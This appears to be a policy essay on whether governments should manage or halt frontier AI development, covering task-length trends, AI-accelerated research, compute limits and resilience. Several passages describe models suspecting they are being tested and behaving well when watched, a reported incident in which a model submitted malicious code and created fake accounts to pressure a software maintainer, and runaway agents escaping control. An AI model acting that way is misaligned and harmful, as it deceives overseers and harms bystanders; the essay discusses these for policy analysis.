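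The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares estimates derived from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work at the companies. For tasks on which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Yet OpenAI also reports that its agents complete nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without help, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. Both can be true, because an 80 per cent success rate is much harder to reach than a 50 per cent one. The lower rate is good enough for a researcher who can discard the failures, but not for a hospital.

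METR's newer tasks also show a gap between AI's coding and its judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

These doubts matter a great deal for forecasting superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, but they do little to justify the government's timetable. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, task lengths would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between editions of the Chronic Risks Analysis.

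AI development may also speed up, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) took this as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He still considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable, because researchers could run short of computing power for experiments.

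People inside AI companies have less time to check the work their AI agents do. According to ai-monitor, each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly 48 hours of agent work per working day, up from four hours at the start of the year. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

Governments could fix part of the problem by tying assessments to AI progress instead of the calendar. For instance, a ministry could reassess AI whenever the length of the tasks it can complete doubled, much as Naver retests its models when their performance jumps. Laws can also stay useful for a long time if they set a duty and leave the technical detail to regulators. Employers have had to apply the duty in Britain's 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act to machines invented since then. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business,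 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The guidance under such a duty would still need constant revision. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

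### Tests that the model recognises

Faster assessments help only if they measure the right thing. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), the directors of the AI Security Institute, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

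One reason is that models increasingly suspect they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in a misalignment test.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most one harmful act in 10,000 tasks. A developer runs 30,000 tests and sees no harmful act, which would normally give 95 per cent confidence that the model is within the limit. But if the model suspected a test 96 per cent of the time, and always behaves well when it does, only 1,200 of the tests show how it acts when it thinks nobody is watching. The developer can then be confident only that the rate is below

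$$\frac{3}{1{,}200} = \frac{1}{400},$$

so the true rate could be 25 times the limit. If the next model suspects a test every time, no number of such tests will help.

That is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test does not necessarily act differently. In July 2026, during one of the institute's own cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the improvement could come from better training or from greater suspicion of being tested.

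In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. If he is right, slowing AI development will not by itself produce the missing evidence.

This problem affects tests of ability less. A model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks, so if it guides a novice through a dangerous procedure, the developer can believe the result. If the model fails, it may be holding back. A test can therefore give a good reason to stop a release, but a much weaker reason to allow one.

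Regulators could also limit how a company works, and an inspector can check compliance with those limits without relying on the model's behaviour. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, making, evaluating and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. An inspector could check whether a person approved each change, although approval means little if that person had only ten minutes to review an hour of work.

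Even a numerical limit on the pace of research is hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's estimate of the current speed-up is also about two, but with a range of 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company said that it "may imminently meet" it. Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Treating an uncertain limit as crossed is the cautious choice, but the company made that choice itself.

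### The case for stopping

Supporters of a halt think companies should not run a risk that nobody can measure, because nobody can show that it is below any limit. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and in November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Some scientists also support a ban. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building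 it.

Some opponents of AI development also object to risk management, because it can make dangerous work look acceptable. A company that publishes a risk report looks responsible, and a government that reads the report appears to have agreed to the risk, even if it had no power to refuse. British banks similarly drew false comfort from the three lines of defence. Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, made a related complaint about AI companies' policies in a 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, but he wanted companies to do risk management properly, starting with a stated limit on risk.

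A proper limit on risk would often require stopping AI development. If governments made AI developers prove safety first, as offshore operators must, today's tests would probably not be good enough to justify training much more capable models. Anyone who accepts a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and believes that nobody can rule out a risk of 1 in 100 would have to support a halt.

The criticism that risk management lends approval to AI development is fair when applied to governments' current practice, but less fair when applied to the method itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has not defined which risks from AI are acceptable and has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Without a limit on acceptable risk or the power to halt deployment, a review can make recommendations but cannot block a model.

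The two camps would still disagree about when to restart. A strict regulator would let a company resume once it had produced adequate evidence. Supporters of a ban fear that a company with billions of pounds at stake will always produce something that looks adequate, and that one mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Their fear is reasonable where a model might behave differently when tested. It is a less convincing reason to stop work on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe however they behave.

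### What a ban would have to include

Banning "precursor" traits does not avoid the measurement problem, because officials would still have to test models for those traits. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity even if a model behaves differently when tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring.

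Such a limit on computing power would become less restrictive over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could therefore stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. If AI doubled the rate of progress, the model could be one that would have needed 64 times as much. Somebody would have to track the research and keep lowering the limit, or restrict the research as well.

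Weapons treaties show what happens when monitoring is missing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. Syria still hid some of its weapons, so inspection does not catch everything.

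A ban on AI would also need someone responsible for it in each country, a way to detect violations and a penalty for them. Supporters of risk management are right that these are largely risk management tools, but this does not refute the case for a ban, because a government could use the same tools and set the acceptable level of risk at zero.

Burnham responded to the institute's letter by proposing a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, and has not called for a ban. Under the compact, people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents, and independent experts would check that developers were managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. None of the four guardrails Burnham listed covers what should happen if the experts find that a developer cannot manage the risks.

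### Anthropic's six weeks

Companies could also hold back without waiting for governments. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, none of them forced by an incident. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

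Anthropic's delay is good evidence that a leading developer will give up some time voluntarily, but it does little to show that voluntary delay makes much difference. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks, so a six-week halt by the whole industry would be noticeable but short. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors kept working. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. Competition law also makes it risky for rival companies to agree to slow down.

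The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped some of its own work after the July incident, in a way that looks more like established risk management. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and named three changes to make before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing about two months after pausing it, once it had made the changes. Because it had set these conditions in advance, outsiders could judge the restart against them. Anthropic's pause on releases is similar because it lasts until the filters improve, but a delay in training that ends in January could end without any improvement in alignment.

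### Preparing to recover

Another response to unmeasurable risk is to put less effort into predicting harm and more into coping with it. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society which tries to anticipate every danger will waste resources on dangers that never come, and will lose the wealth and experience that help it recover from surprises. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, apply a similar idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to make resilience the centre of AI policy, for example by strengthening cyber defences. They think restricting powerful AI to a few controlled developers would make society more fragile.

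Fallbacks are attractive when risk assessments go out of date within months. For example, a hospital with paper records does not need to predict what will disable its computers.

Resilience can even lower the risk of extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, described the chance of extinction in a 2020 paper, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, as a product of three chances: that a catastrophe starts, that it grows to a global scale, and that it then kills everyone. With invented figures of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the result is

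$$0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.001.$$

Halving any of the three halves the total, so food stores that help survivors can be worth as much as better laboratories.

The argument works less well for AI that resists control, because such a system might attack the means of recovery. If people could never regain control once they had lost it worldwide, the last figure would be close to 100 per cent and preparing for the aftermath would achieve nothing. All the protection would have to come from preventing an escape or containing it early, and containment would have to be fast. If the number of escaped copies of an agent doubled every hour, there would be about a million copies by the end of a response that took 20 hours, compared with about a thousand if it took 10.

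Governments should probably spend more on rehearsing a fast response, but resilience cannot replace prevention. Wildavsky conceded that anticipation works better for dangers that people understand well, but extreme AI risk is poorly understood and may also leave no chance to learn.

### Is extreme AI risk overstated?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loss of control is likely. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and people will not hand over important decisions to systems they cannot rely on. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues also reject the forecast, and they object to the attention it gets. When thousands of people called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the four replied that the appeal focused on hypothetical risks and ignored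 present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

Naam's figures give the forecast some support, as does the weakness of models at tasks that need judgement. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But people have already handed a good deal of work to AI. Ginns and colleagues report that Anthropic's models lead 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. According to ai-monitor, the share was less than 1 per cent in February. AI companies can change quickly, and one could produce a dangerous system long before the average office adopted it.

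Bender and Gebru's worry about attention can be partly tested. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They were still more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

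Money and officials' time are limited in a way that public concern is not. Britain's public documents, though, have mostly neglected extreme risks rather than present harms, as the Chronic Risks Analysis showed. Many measures also address both. A rule requiring companies to report incidents, for example, would cover a biased benefits system as well as an AI agent that escaped human control. Measures that matter only in the extreme case, such as research on whether models hide their aims, do compete with work on present harms, and sceptics can reasonably ask for better evidence before paying for them.

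### What evidence would change minds?

Supporters of a halt should worry less if researchers could find a model's aims without relying on its good behaviour in tests. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. If outside teams could do this repeatedly with much more capable models that suspected they were being tested, regulators would have better evidence than a clean test record. If the teams began to fail as models improved, supporters of risk management should accept that their own criterion requires a halt.

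The international exercise described earlier would help test the case for resilience. That case would be stronger if officials disconnected the runaway agents within an hour, and much weaker if they took a weekend.

Sceptics should reconsider if models improve as quickly on judgement as on coding, or if companies' own agents progress from reliably completing tasks that take minutes to reliably completing tasks that take days. People who expect a runaway acceleration should reconsider if AI takes over most of the research at a company and its models improve no faster. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check, according to Newsroom America. But the companies already have much of the other evidence. Naam, who thinks forecasters exaggerate AI's progress, and Cotra, who thinks AI is dramatically speeding up research, both want the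 companies to publish this evidence.
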